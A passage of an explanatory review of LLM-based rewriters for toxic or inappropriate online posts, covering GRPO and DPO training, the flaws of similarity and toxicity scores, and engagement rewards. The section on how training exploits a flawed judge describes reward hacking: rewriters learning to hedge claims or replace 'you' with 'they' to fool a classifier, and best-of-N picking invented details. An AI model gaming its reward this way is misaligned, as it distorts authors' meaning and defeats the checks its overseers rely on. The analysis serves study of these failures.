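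The formula also rewards cautious editing. Half of the reward is the share of edits that pass, regardless of how many there are, so a model that only corrects one capital letter gets the maximum for that half. If the argument's appropriateness is still 0.1, the total reward is 0.55. A model that makes more substantial edits, half of which pass, and brings appropriateness to 0.5 gets a reward of 0.5.

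This reward measures similarity one edit at a time, whereas the 2024 reward compared the whole edited argument with the original. It therefore does not measure the edits' combined effect.

### Training without a value model

Ziegenbein and colleagues trained the editor with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for teaching a model to solve maths problems. It is now widely used for reasoning models, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). PPO, the algorithm behind the 2024 system, needs a value model, which is usually about as large as the policy. GRPO does without one. It estimates the expected reward by sampling several outputs for the same prompt and averaging their rewards:

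1. The policy writes eight lists of edits for the same argument.
2. The program computes a reward for each list.
3. The advantage of a list is its reward minus the average of the eight.
4. Training makes every token in an above-average list more likely and every token in a below-average list less likely, with the same clipping as in PPO.

If the average reward is 0.60, the list that earned 0.675 has an advantage of 0.075, and one that earned 0.50 has an advantage of −0.10. The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and averages the loss over the length of each output. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that both steps distort training. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which all outputs score about the same, and averaging over length gives long, bad outputs a smaller penalty per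 token. The paper proposes a variant called Dr. GRPO that omits both steps, and Ziegenbein and colleagues used that variant's loss. They kept the KL penalty as weak as in the 2024 system. They trained the policy on two passes through the arguments used to train that system, and it generated 568,592 lists.

GRPO's drawback for this task is that it gives every token of an output the same advantage when the reward comes only at the end, as Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) prove in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*. The list that earned 0.675 was above average, so training makes its failed edit more likely along with the three good ones. Over many lists this partly evens out, since failed edits lower the reward on average. But the program has already tested every edit separately, and averaging the results discards that information. *DeepSeekMath*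 also describes a form of GRPO that rewards each step of a solution, and rewarding each edit in a list might work similarly.

### What an author could refuse

Suppose the editor suggests three changes to the invented post about school uniforms:

| Words to replace | Replacement | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Only an idiot would want | There is no good reason to want | Removes the insult |
| cost | can cost | Weakens the point about poor families |
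| nobody has shown | it is not clear that | Turns a claim about the evidence into uncertainty |

An author who accepts only the edit to the opening words removes the insult and keeps the claims as firm as before. If the author accepts every edit, the post reads, "There is no good reason to want school uniforms. They can cost poor families money, and it is not clear that they help anyone learn." If the model had offered those sentences as a single full rewrite, the author would have had to accept the weaker claims or keep the insult.

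The three tests would help little in choosing between these edits. The edits are all short and grammatical, and the appropriateness classifier might well reward the hedging too. The author has to notice that two of the edits concede part of their position, and experiments with writers are needed to find out how often people notice this.

Showing edits separately may make changes in meaning easier to spot. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, changed the meaning of one sentence in each of 80 passages, for example by replacing "roughly" with "exactly". Four language models then judged whether the passage still meant the same. They also judged a version that kept the altered sentence but reworded everything around it. The models wrongly approved the reworded version more often, by 23 to 60 percentage points depending on the model. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, rejected a change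 from "often" to "always" when it was the only edit, but approved the same change inside a rewrite, calling the shift "minor".

Kaliutau's judges were models, and people may judge differently. The rewording may also have changed the meaning in other places, since a review of 24 rewrites found a possible further shift in 20. Further shifts should have made the judges stricter, but they became more lenient. A short checklist covering points such as certainty, frequency and scope reduced wrong approvals to at most one each for three judges, and to 19 out of 80 for the fourth.

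### Results after one round

Ziegenbein and colleagues tested the editor on the same 225 arguments as in 2024. They used a comparison program to extract edits from the older system's full rewrites. In the table, "made appropriate" is the share of arguments that the classifier accepted after all suggested edits were applied, including edits that failed a test. Similarity is the BERTScore between the whole edited argument and the original.

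| System | Edits passing all tests | Passing edits per argument | Made appropriate | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 system, equal weights | 23.3% | 0.6 | 0.551 | 0.436 |
| Llama before training | 54.3% | 4.3 | 0.404 | 0.707 |
| Trained with all three tests | 66.9% | 5.4 | 0.422 | 0.742 |
| Trained without pattern test | 70.9% | 4.4 | 0.431 | 0.745 |
| Trained without similarity test | 51.1% | 3.5 | 0.667 | 0.545 |
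| Trained without fluency test | 33.3% | 4.9 | 0.760 | 0.406 |
| Trained for appropriateness only | 31.6% | 2.0 | 0.898 | 0.326 |
| Gemini 2.5, prompted | 49.9% | 3.3 | 0.511 | 0.675 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 61.8% | 7.5 | 0.618 | 0.630 |

Reinforcement learning added about 13 of the 44 percentage points between the older system's 23.3% and the trained editor's 66.9%. Llama had already reached 54.3% with the prompt alone, and that earlier gain came from the newer model and a prompt that asks for edits. Some gain from training was to be expected, because the same tests supplied the reward and measured the result.

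Training made the arguments only slightly more appropriate. The share that the classifier accepted rose from 0.404 to 0.422, or from 0.298 to 0.364 when the program applied only the edits that passed the tests. When Ziegenbein and colleagues rewarded the same model for appropriateness alone, the share reached 0.898, but the texts had little in common with the originals. The tests keep the edited text close to the original, but as a result more than half of the arguments remain inappropriate after one round.

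The editor also performs worst on hostility. Of its edits aimed at toxic emotions, 67.8% passed all the tests, compared with 76.2% of those aimed at unclear writing. Fluency was the main obstacle, probably because removing anger often requires restructuring the sentence.

Ziegenbein and colleagues also trained versions of the model with one of the tests left out. Without the fluency test, only about a third of the edits passed, and the model changed far more of the text. Without the similarity test, the edited text was also further from the original. The pattern test is harder to justify. The model trained without it had the highest share of passing edits in the table, even though edits still had to meet the pattern test to count as passing, and its results for appropriateness and similarity were about the same. Ziegenbein and colleagues conclude that all three tests contribute, but the main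 benefit of the pattern test seems to be more passing edits per argument.

With no special training, GPT-5 did nearly as well as the trained editor on the share of passing edits. It also suggested more edits and made more arguments appropriate, but it moved further from the originals. Newer models have replaced both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), for example, tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether a small trained editor still has any advantage over a good prompt.

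Three native English speakers rated 200 edits from 1 to 5 and saw little difference between the trained and untrained models. For human-likeness, the trained editor averaged 4.46, untrained Llama 4.42 and the 2024 system 3.97. The trained editor was significantly better than untrained Llama only on fluency, where the averages were 4.46 and 4.38. The trained editor still made some bad mistakes. One author wrote that some children "don't understand anything expect physical education", presumably meaning "except". The editor changed this to "may not understand the value of expect physical education", which adds a hedge and breaks the sentence.

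### What happens over eleven rounds

Ziegenbein and colleagues ran the editor repeatedly on its own output to make more arguments appropriate. They stopped after 11 rounds, when the share of appropriate arguments had levelled off.

| Round | Edits passing similarity test | Edits passing all tests | Similarity to original argument | Made appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.5% | 66.9% | 0.742 | 0.422 |
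| 3 | 86.2% | 51.9% | 0.650 | 0.520 |
| 5 | 85.3% | 46.7% | 0.591 | 0.596 |
| 7 | 84.3% | 40.4% | 0.550 | 0.622 |
| 9 | 85.8% | 37.6% | 0.524 | 0.627 |
| 11 | 84.7% | 37.5% | 0.499 | 0.662 |

Even in the last round, about 85% of the edits stayed close enough to their input to pass the similarity test. But the whole argument's similarity to the original fell by 0.243, while appropriateness rose by 0.240. Similarity also dropped with only passing edits applied, from 0.842 to 0.540, so edits that failed the tests can't explain the fall.

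This can happen because the test compares each edit with the sentence it changes, and from the second round on, the model may have written that sentence. In the post about uniforms, "nobody has shown they help anyone learn" might become "nobody has clearly shown they help anyone learn". The next round might turn that into "it is not clear whether they help anyone learn", and the one after into "they may help some pupils learn". Each edit is small, but together they turn the author's objection to uniforms into a reason in favour of them.

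The threshold allows a lot of drift. If the score is cosine similarity, as is usual for embeddings, 0.6757 corresponds to an angle of about 47.5 degrees between the old sentence and the new one. In the worst case, two successive edits at that limit add up to 95 degrees, where the similarity is slightly below zero. Most edits change far less than this, but passing the test twice doesn't guarantee that the final sentence is similar to the original.

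Drift can also build up within a single round of many edits. In the version trained without the fluency test, 95.3% of edits passed the similarity test, yet the similarity of the whole argument was only 0.406.

Ziegenbein and colleagues interpret the fall in BERTScore as a drift in meaning, towards "a generic state of appropriateness" and away from what the writer intended. A lower score doesn't prove that the writers' positions changed, and people's rewrites in the 2024 study scored even lower. The researchers did not count how many arguments lost or reversed their stance. They also write that the arguments became less fluent, but the perplexity they report fell from 38.50 to 26.62, which normally indicates better fluency. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, which would fit with the arguments becoming more generic.

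Other experiments with repeated rewriting found similar effects. Laban and colleagues gave 19 models work documents to edit 20 times, in pairs of tasks where the second should undo the first. The three best models preserved 94% to 97% of the content after two edits, but on average only about 75% after 20. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but finished at 48% and 64%, so results after two edits were a poor guide to results after 20. In one case in *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), the same Llama model increasingly distorted a news article as it repeatedly translated it to Thai and back. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), 15 rounds of paraphrasing settled into a few recurring phrasings. In *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), models rewrote each other's text in chains, and its toxicity and positivity moved towards stable levels. An editor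 that runs until its scores stop changing may therefore be giving different authors' posts much the same tone.

Three judges compared versions of 100 arguments in pairs for overall quality. The version from round 11 ranked first for 82% of the arguments, compared with 9% for the version from round 1. Ziegenbein and colleagues take this as evidence that the method works. But as in 2024, readers strongly preferred a version that was further from the author's words.

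Small edits are therefore fairly safe if the editor runs once and the author checks each suggestion against the original post. Over 11 rounds the editor made about 27 passing edits per argument, which is a lot to check for one post. Later edits also depend on earlier ones, because refusing an early edit may remove the words that a later one was meant to change. Ziegenbein and colleagues recommend that a person review the suggestions, although the system can run without one. Anyone who wants several rounds could compare each new version with the original post and stop when a claim disappears or becomes weaker. The similarity test can't do this in its present form, and a BERTScore for the whole argument would only show that something had changed.

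## How well toxicity and similarity scores judge a rewrite

Ziegenbein and colleagues train their rewriters on automatic scores, and researchers use similar scores to measure the results. If the scores are wrong, a rewriter can score well while misrepresenting what a post's author said. Much of the evidence on these scores comes from research on detoxification, which means rewriting toxic text in neutral words. This evidence suggests that similarity scores mainly measure how much of the wording survives, and that toxicity scores can depend on words that are not hostile.

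### A rewriter that scores higher than people

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, trained a rewriter in two stages. They started from ParaDetox, Logacheva and colleagues' collection of about 11,000 toxic sentences with neutral paraphrases. They took a fifth of the training pairs, dropped those in which the two sentences had drifted too far apart, and trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to imitate the remaining 2,011. Then they trained both models with GRPO on all the toxic training sentences, without showing them the human paraphrases. The model wrote four candidates for each sentence, and each candidate earned a reward:

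reward = λ × probability of being non-toxic + similarity to the original

Yu and colleagues took the probability from a classifier they trained themselves and the similarity from an embedding model. In the final version, λ was 5, so toxicity counted five times as much as similarity. The table gives results, in percent, for 671 test sentences. The joint score multiplies the other three scores for each sentence and averages the products.

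| Rewrites by | Non-toxic | Similarity | Fluent | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.5 | 77.3 | 88.2 | 65.4 |
| DetoxLLM | 95.4 | 59.2 | 97.6 | 54.7 |
| YOPO | 82.3 | 89.4 | 87.0 | 62.6 |
| Llama, imitation of all pairs | 86.1 | 83.1 | 93.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama, imitation and GRPO | 96.0 | 82.4 | 88.4 | 69.6 |

DetoxLLM, one of the two earlier systems, learned from rewrites by ChatGPT, which tends to rephrase whole sentences. Its output is clean but often far from the original. YOPO, the other earlier system, makes smaller changes but leaves about 18% of the sentences toxic. The Llama model trained with GRPO avoids both problems and scores higher than people in every column.

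Yu and colleagues suggest that such a model could replace human annotators when researchers build new datasets. The scores only weakly support this. Nobody read and rated the outputs, and people lose similarity points whenever they reword a sentence, even if they keep its meaning. One of the sample rewrites that the researchers put into a prompt for comparison models also suggests a loose standard for preserving meaning. The original complains that the Catholic Church welcomes an unrepentant serial rapist more readily than a married homosexual. The rewrite, "The church is full of unrighteous people", drops that comparison.

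The model also did less well on unfamiliar text. On sentences from DetoxLLM's dataset, which contain web links, usernames and emojis, only 71% of its rewrites counted as non-toxic.

### One word can reverse a claim

A rewriter could change one word of the invented post about school uniforms, so that "They cost poor families money" becomes "They save poor families money". The other nineteen words, including the insult, would stay the same, but a reason against uniforms would become a reason for them.

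BERTScore matches each word to its closest counterpart. In a rough calculation that assumes unchanged words match at 1 and changed words at 0.6, the version with "save" scores 0.98, even though it misstates the author's argument. The faithful rewrite scores lower, at about 0.91, because it changes more words, replacing "Only an idiot would want" with "There is no good reason to want".

Similarity scores can miss a reversal of meaning. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Nine embedding models gave the paraphrase similarity scores between 0.82 and 0.95 and the negation scores between 0.93 and 0.97. None of them rated the paraphrase as closer. In a larger test on sentences with near-perfect paraphrases, eight models rated the paraphrase as closer than the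 negation 77% of the time on average.

In *LexFlip*, Baral (2026) ran a more systematic test on Quebec statutes, making 373 small edits to French sentences, such as replacing *doit* (must) with *peut* (may), which turns a duty into an option. With one version of BERTScore, an identical sentence scored 1.000, an unrelated sentence from the same statutes scored 0.193, and the edited sentences averaged 0.982. Reversing a sentence's legal meaning therefore lowered the score by about 2% of the gap between identical and unrelated sentences. For the other six embedding-based scores in the test, the drop was between 2% and 4% of that gap.

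Legal sentences are more formal than posts, and Baral chose edits that would be hard to detect. But posts also depend on words such as "not", "must" and "nobody", and a rewriter that softens those words makes the same kind of edit.

### What readers object to in local edits and full rewrites

A rewrite can also score high on similarity while leaving the hostility in place. Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, compared two ways of prompting the same model, Qwen 2.5 7B. With one prompt, the model received the harmful words in a sentence and could change only those. With the other, it could rewrite the whole sentence. Thirty-one native or highly proficient English speakers judged both versions of 60 sentences without knowing which was which. They chose the better detoxified version, or neither, and gave one main reason for their choice.

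The full rewrite won on 39 sentences and the local edit on 15, with no clear winner on 6. Park had labelled half of the sentences as strongly harmful and half as mild. The local edit won 14 to 13 on the strongly harmful sentences but lost 26 to 1 on the mild ones. The labels are rough, since Park assigned some by hand and derived the rest from another dataset's categories, so something other than severity may explain the difference.

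The reasons people gave are more informative than the totals. When they preferred a full rewrite, the most common reason was that the local edit had left too much harm (36%). When they preferred a local edit, it was that the full rewrite had changed too much (42%). Three of the sentences illustrate what went wrong:

- **Harm left in place.** The original calls someone a "fucking waste of space". The local edit deletes only the swear word, so the person is still a waste of space. The full rewrite says that they don't seem to be contributing much, and people preferred it by 25 to 4.
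- **Stance lost.** The original calls someone a liar and a fraud. The full rewrite suggests that there may be a misunderstanding and proposes clarifying the situation. People preferred the local edit, which says the person is "not being entirely honest", by 23 to 8.
- **Intent reversed.** The original calls a comment "dumb" and tells its author to think before speaking. The local edit changes "dumb" to "thoughtful", which turns criticism into praise. People preferred the full rewrite by 26 to 4.

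Even the winning rewrite of the liar-and-fraud sentence weakens the claim considerably. It changes "Everyone knows you're fake" to a remark that some people might have concerns about the person's authenticity. Judges who compare two rewrites can only pick the one that weakens the original less.

A researcher could make either local edits or full rewrites look better by choosing how much weight to give similarity and toxicity scores. On the 30 sentences where Park compared the two methods, local edits averaged 0.911 on BERTScore, a measure of similarity, and full rewrites averaged 0.862, but full rewrites reduced toxicity more. When Park combined both scores, local edits won 87% of the comparisons with all the weight on similarity and 23% with all the weight on toxicity. The weight in the 2024 system similarly determined whether the model learned to copy the text or replace it.

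People judged rewrites from only one small model, and the two prompts differed in more than the information about harmful words. The win rates may not apply to current models, but a developer could check any model for the same failures.

### Losing the author's anger

An author can be angry without being toxic, and that anger may be part of the message. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites*, give the example of a customer who complains rudely about a slow delivery. If software turns the complaint into a polite question, the support agent may not realise that the customer is upset.

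Researchers built a test set of 1,556 toxic Chinese texts, each with a rewrite that removes the toxicity but keeps the negative feeling. They had 17 language models rewrite the texts and used a classifier to label the tone of each result as toxic, neutral or polite. The goal was a neutral tone, meaning acceptable but still dissatisfied. GPT-4o's rewrites were neutral in 67% of cases, the highest share of any model, too polite in 15% and still toxic in 18%. DeepSeek-R1 and the two small Llama models were too polite in more than 21% of cases. OpenAI's o1 was too polite in only 5%, but 39% of its rewrites were still toxic.

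Similarity scores did little to identify overly polite rewrites. All 17 models scored between 92 and 96 out of 100 for content preservation, although the share of overly polite rewrites varied from 5% to 22%. Annotators compared 100 pairs of polite and dissatisfied rewrites, choosing the one that better kept the author's intent while removing toxicity. They chose the dissatisfied version 79 times.

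The tone classifier was trained on the same dataset that supplied the test, so it may be less accurate on other text. The test set is also fairly mild, because Wang and colleagues excluded hate speech and direct personal attacks, and their annotators discarded 2,856 of 5,132 candidates as too toxic to rewrite. The test therefore leaves out many of the posts that moderators worry about most.

### Asking a language model whether the meaning survived

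Because similarity scores miss so much, researchers increasingly ask a language model to compare the original post with its rewrite. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLM in the Loop* to build ParaDeHate, a collection of 8,276 hateful posts with milder versions. GPT-4o-mini wrote each milder version, then answered yes or no to whether it kept the meaning and whether it was still toxic. The researchers planned to discard any rewrite that failed either check.

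The model was therefore checking its own rewrites, and the checks seem to have been lenient. The researchers began with 11,905 posts. The model refused to rewrite 4,103 of them, but a different prompt produced rewrites for 474 of those. That leaves 8,276, which is the size of the finished dataset. If these counts are complete, no rewrite failed either check.

In an earlier trial on ParaDetox sentences, Yuan and colleagues compared the model's yes-or-no answers with a cosine similarity threshold of 0.70. Cohen's kappa was 0.55, which is moderate agreement beyond chance. Agreement between the two methods would not prove that either was right. The negated sentences in Cao's example all scored above 0.90, so a threshold of 0.70 would probably accept most rewrites that reverse the original meaning.

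A program that copied every hateful post unchanged scored 1.00 for content preservation. One that only deleted toxic words scored 0.96, and the model's rewrites scored 0.74.

Other tests of language models as judges gave mixed results. When Baral asked a DeepSeek model to rate legal meaning out of ten, it gave the reversed sentences 6.69 on average. Much of this leniency came from a scoring guide that took off one point per error and counted a reversal as a single error. With a plainer instruction, the model penalised reversals much more. In Park's study, GPT-4o agreed with people on 67% of the sentences where both had a clear preference. Both usually preferred full rewrites, so they would often have agreed by chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, was only about 0.07.

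The scoring method can also change which system ranks first. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) describes an entry to a detoxification contest that ranked first in several languages on the automatic scores. When the organisers rescored the entries with a language model trained on human preferences, the GemDetox entry dropped to third.

### What toxicity scores react to

The toxicity score can also be wrong. In ParaDeHate, the classifier classified 31% of the hateful posts as non-toxic when the program had copied them unchanged. A rewriter could leave those posts as they were and still get full marks on both toxicity and similarity.

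Classifiers also flag harmless text as toxic. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, studied 1.25 million human-labelled comments on news articles. Among the comments that people considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those with no "you" or related form, but 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

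To test whether the pronoun itself was responsible, the researchers replaced "you" with "they" in a sample of clearly harmless replies deep in a thread. The share that Haiku flagged fell from 28% to 20%. Adding "you" to harmless comments increased flagging. All seven language models in the study flagged comments containing "you" too often, and showing them the comment that a reply was answering did not solve the problem.

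This matters for rewriting because people often say "you" when they reply to each other. It will probably matter more soon, since researchers are likely to turn to language models when Google's Perspective tool, which many earlier studies used, closes at the end of 2026. A model can be accurate overall and still have this bias. When Yue and Vance had each model flag as many comments as people did, a version of Haiku agreed with the human labels better than Google's Gemma model did, but it distorted how toxicity changes over a conversation more than Gemma did.

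Classifiers can also penalise a dialect. In 2019 Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Newer classifiers may have a smaller or larger gap. A rewriter trained on a score with this bias would learn to replace the dialect with standard English, even in posts that weren't rude.

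### How training exploits a flawed judge

A scoring error that is tolerable in a one-off measurement can do more damage when the score is used as a training reward. Any score reflects both the quality of the rewrite and some error. If several rewrites are equally good, the one with the most favourable error gets the highest reward, and training makes rewrites like it more common. This can happen without the model understanding the error, as long as it sometimes produces wording that benefits from it.

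In a sample of comments that people considered toxic, replacing "you" with "they" reduced the share that Haiku flagged from 74% to 65%. A rewriter trained on Haiku's flags could therefore learn to turn insults addressed to a person into insults about them. The similarity score would hardly fall, because only the pronouns would change.

GRPO can amplify even a small bias. Suppose the model writes four versions of the uniform post, all without the insult. Two keep "nobody has shown" and two say "it is not clear that". The classifier slightly prefers the hedged wording and gives it 0.94 instead of 0.90, while similarity is 0.84 for the hedged versions and 0.85 for the firm ones. With the reward of Yu and colleagues, the results are:

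- firm: 5 × 0.90 + 0.85 = 5.35
- hedged: 5 × 0.94 + 0.84 = 5.54

The average reward is 5.445 and the standard deviation is 0.095. Yu and colleagues kept the division by the standard deviation, so the hedged versions get an advantage of +1 and the firm ones −1. The advantages would have been the same if the rewards had differed by only 0.002. Without the division, as in the 2026 system of Ziegenbein and colleagues, a small bias has a small effect on each update, but the effects still add up if the bias always points the same way.

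Yu and colleagues used one toxicity classifier in the reward and another to measure the final results. Raising λ, the weight on the reward's classifier, from 1 to 5 increased the share of non-toxic rewrites from 92.9% to 96.0%, but raising it to 7 lowered the share to 95.2%. They suspect that the reward's classifier was too lenient to detect the remaining toxicity, so giving it more weight taught the model nothing more. This is plausible, but the drop amounts to about five sentences and could be due to chance.

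One partial remedy is to stop rewarding a model for reducing toxicity further than necessary. Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, propose a toxicity score that gives full marks to a rewrite at least as neutral as a person's, and zero to one more toxic than the original. They designed it for evaluation, but the same cap in a reward would remove the incentive to keep making an acceptable post blander. This would require a human rewrite of every training post, or at least a fixed toxicity level that counts as good enough. The cap also would not address rewrites that reverse a post's claim.

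### Better tests of whether the meaning survived

The most promising automatic alternative is to test for entailment, which means checking whether one text must be true if another is. A model trained for this task, known as natural language inference, can check both directions. If the original doesn't entail the rewrite, the rewrite has added or changed something, and if the rewrite doesn't entail the original, it has dropped or weakened something.

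When an edit reversed the law in Baral's test, a two-way entailment score fell by 67% of the gap between its scores for identical and unrelated texts, compared with 2% to 4% for the similarity scores. But the entailment model gave sentences an average score of only 0.78 when compared with themselves, so a strict threshold would reject many perfect copies. The edits also resembled the examples such models usually train on, and Baral did not check whether harmless paraphrases would keep a high score. Baral recommends using such scores to decide which texts a person should review first, not to approve texts automatically.

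Checking a whole post in this way would penalise a rewriter for removing the insult, because "only an idiot would want school uniforms" is part of what the original says. It makes more sense to list the claims worth keeping and check them one by one:

| Claim in the original | Claim in the rewrite | Original implies rewrite | Rewrite implies original |
|---|---|---|---|
| They cost poor families money | They can cost poor families money | Yes | No |
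| They cost poor families money | They save poor families money | No | No |
| Nobody has shown they help anyone learn | It is not clear that they help anyone learn | Roughly | No |
| None | They may help pupils feel they belong | No | Not applicable |

A check that runs only from the original to the rewrite would pass the hedged claim about cost, so catching weakened claims also requires a check from the rewrite to the original.

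Every step in comparing a post with its rewrite has to detect changes in logic, such as an added "not". *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) warns that embeddings can miss a negation even when they compare single extracted claims. Turning sentences into diagrams of their meaning doesn't automatically help. *FOLBench* (2026) notes that a common score for such diagrams counts overlapping parts, so two diagrams that differ only in a "not" can still score about 0.95.

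Researchers can also retrain a score to make it more sensitive to particular errors. In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh (2023) did this for negation with BLEURT, a learned score for generated text. On a benchmark of deliberate translation errors, retraining raised BLEURT's sensitivity to negation from 0.15 to 0.93, but its sensitivity to missing adjectives and adverbs barely changed, from 0.05 to 0.07. That would be a problem for judging rewrites, because words such as "often" and "always" greatly affect how strong a claim is.

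A stance check is simpler. People or a classifier read the original and the rewrite separately and rate each from strongly against to strongly in favour. This would catch the version of the uniform post that endorses both sides, and probably the one that hedges. It could miss the change from "cost" to "save", since the post as a whole would still oppose uniforms. Stance checks are therefore useful for screening many posts, but claim checks are better for judging a single rewrite.

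A post's author can answer questions that toxicity and similarity scores can't, such as whether "dumb" was a considered judgement or a careless word. None of the detoxification studies described here asked the people who had written the posts. A test could show authors the original and the rewrite side by side and ask about each claim separately, because people can easily say yes to a general question such as "Is this all right?" without checking. Some of the rewrites should deliberately reverse a claim, so that the researchers can see how often authors notice. The researchers could also test the automatic scores against the authors' decisions to accept or refuse each rewrite, which existing datasets don't include.

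## What happens when engagement is part of the reward

Platforms earn money from attention, so a company that trains a rewriter has a reason to reward engagement (such as clicks, likes, replies and shares) as well as civility. Zeng, Huang and colleagues, who built such tools at Nextdoor, write in *Large Language Models for Social Networks* (2024) that social networks have an incentive to maximise interaction between users. Two other reasons to reward engagement are that the data is easy to collect, since users produce it anyway, and that a civil rewrite has to be read to do much good.

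Rewarding engagement can conflict with reducing hostility because hostile posts often attract attention. *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts* (2025) notes that posts which draw toxic replies often carry strong emotions, which also drive engagement. In *Polarization by Default* (2026), language models asked to pick "engaging" posts chose ones that were more toxic than average, while asking for "informative" posts had the opposite effect.

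How much reducing hostility conflicts with increasing engagement depends on the platform and on which reactions the reward counts. Törnberg (2026), in *The Politics Attention Makes*, trained models to predict engagement from the text of posts, after adjusting for follower numbers and timing. For posts without links on X, insults were associated with more predicted shares, and respect and nuance with fewer. But respect and compassion were associated with more predicted likes on X, Bluesky and Mastodon. Predicted likes on X rose with toxicity up to a Perspective score of about 0.14, then fell. Softening a very toxic post might therefore increase its likes, while removing all of its toxicity might reduce them. These are correlations, so they don't show how rewording a particular post would change its engagement.

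### Choosing the subject line people will click

In 2023, Nextdoor included engagement in the reward for an early deployment that wrote subject lines for notification emails rather than softening posts. Each email contained one user's post, and the subject line had previously been the post's first few words. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which ChatGPT wrote the line instead, and "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get" became "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!" The new line was more informative, but its click rate was only 56% of the old one's.

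The engineers therefore trained a reward model to predict which line users would prefer. For each post, some users received the post's opening words and others received ChatGPT's line. If the click rates differed by more than about 10%, the line with the higher rate counted as the winner. This produced about 50,000 training examples, and ChatGPT's line was the winner in 40% of them. The best reward model picked the winner 67% of the time.

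The system then used best-of-N selection, also called rejection sampling. A generator produces N candidates, the reward model scores them, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. The generator itself does not change. In Nextdoor's main version there were two candidates, the post's opening words and ChatGPT's line. The live test measured the change in user sessions compared with always sending the opening words:

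| Subject line | Change in sessions |
|---|---|
| Written by ChatGPT | −6.5% |
| Extracted from the post by ChatGPT | −2.8% |
| Better of the extracted line and the opening words, chosen by the reward model | +1% |

The winning version also raised weekly active users by 0.4% and advertising revenue by 1%. Part of the improvement came from staying close to the author's words, since ChatGPT did less badly when prompted to extract a line from the post instead of writing a new one.

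Adding candidates helped less than the reward model predicted. The reward model scored the best of five ChatGPT lines 42% higher than a single line, but a live test with up to five candidates showed no clear further gain. Zeng and colleagues suspect that a technical difference in that test added noise. The reward model's errors could also explain the result, since having more candidates makes the program more likely to pick a line that the model overrates. Suppose one candidate in ten contains a catchy invented detail, and the reward model always scores such candidates highest. With one candidate per email, 10% of the emails contain an invented detail. With five, 41% do (1 − 0.9⁵).

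Törnberg applied best-of-N selection to rewriting, with a limit on how far a rewrite could move from the original. GPT-5 mini rewrote nine neutral statements in eight styles, such as angry, personal and informational, and Törnberg selected the versions with the highest scores from the engagement models. Predicted engagement rose by 0.09 to 0.10 on the models' scale under a strict similarity limit, and by 0.40 to 0.59, about four to six times as much, under a looser one. One statement said that participants may submit written comments during a consultation. The version chosen for X became a first-person appeal, with the line "they can't ignore us if enough voices show up". The experiment used only nine statements and no real users saw the results, but it shows how much predicted engagement a platform gives up by keeping rewrites close to the original.

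Some companies have considered training the generator itself on clicks. *PushGen* (2025) describes a system that writes push notifications for videos. Its developers decided against training it on clicks for now. Clicks depend heavily on details such as celebrity names and specific numbers, and the developers feared that reinforcement learning would teach the model to invent such details. Meta did train a model on clicks to write advertisements, and *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that it significantly raised click-through rates in a large live test.

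### Training on pairs with DPO

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a model on pairs of texts without a separate reward model. Each pair contains two responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Like the training of the 2024 rewriter, DPO assumes a reward minus a penalty for drifting, under which the difference in reward between two texts determines how far the best policy shifts the odds between them. DPO uses this relation in reverse, so that a change in the odds implies a difference in reward:

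*g* = β × log(*p*(preferred) / *p*₀(preferred)) − β × log(*p*(rejected) / *p*₀(rejected))

As before, *p* belongs to the model in training and *p*₀ to the starting model. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is:

loss = −log σ(*g*), where σ(*g*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*g*))

The function σ converts the implied difference in reward, *g*, into the probability that a judge would choose the preferred text. At the start, *g* is 0, so the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred text and halves that of the rejected one, *g* rises to 0.139, the probability of that choice rises to 0.535 and the loss falls to 0.626. DPO doesn't generate new outputs during training, so it takes less compute and is more stable than PPO.

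### Engaging news with less polarisation

Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, used an extension of DPO to rewrite news articles for two goals. They had GPT-4o mini rate 13,508 *New York Times* articles from 2019 to 2021 on how engaging and how polarising each was, from 1 to 10. The polarisation rating describes the text rather than its readers' feelings, and in this newspaper a polarising article was mostly one that leaned left. On about 1,000 articles, the ratings correlated with human ones at 0.65 for engagement and 0.72 for polarisation.

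Articles that scored one point higher for engagement scored about 1.1 points higher for polarisation, even when the researchers controlled for topic. GPT-4o mini then wrote a more engaging and a less engaging version of every article. The more engaging versions averaged 8.99 for engagement, up from 7.68, and 5.89 for polarisation, up from 5.53. The less engaging versions averaged about 3.1 on both.

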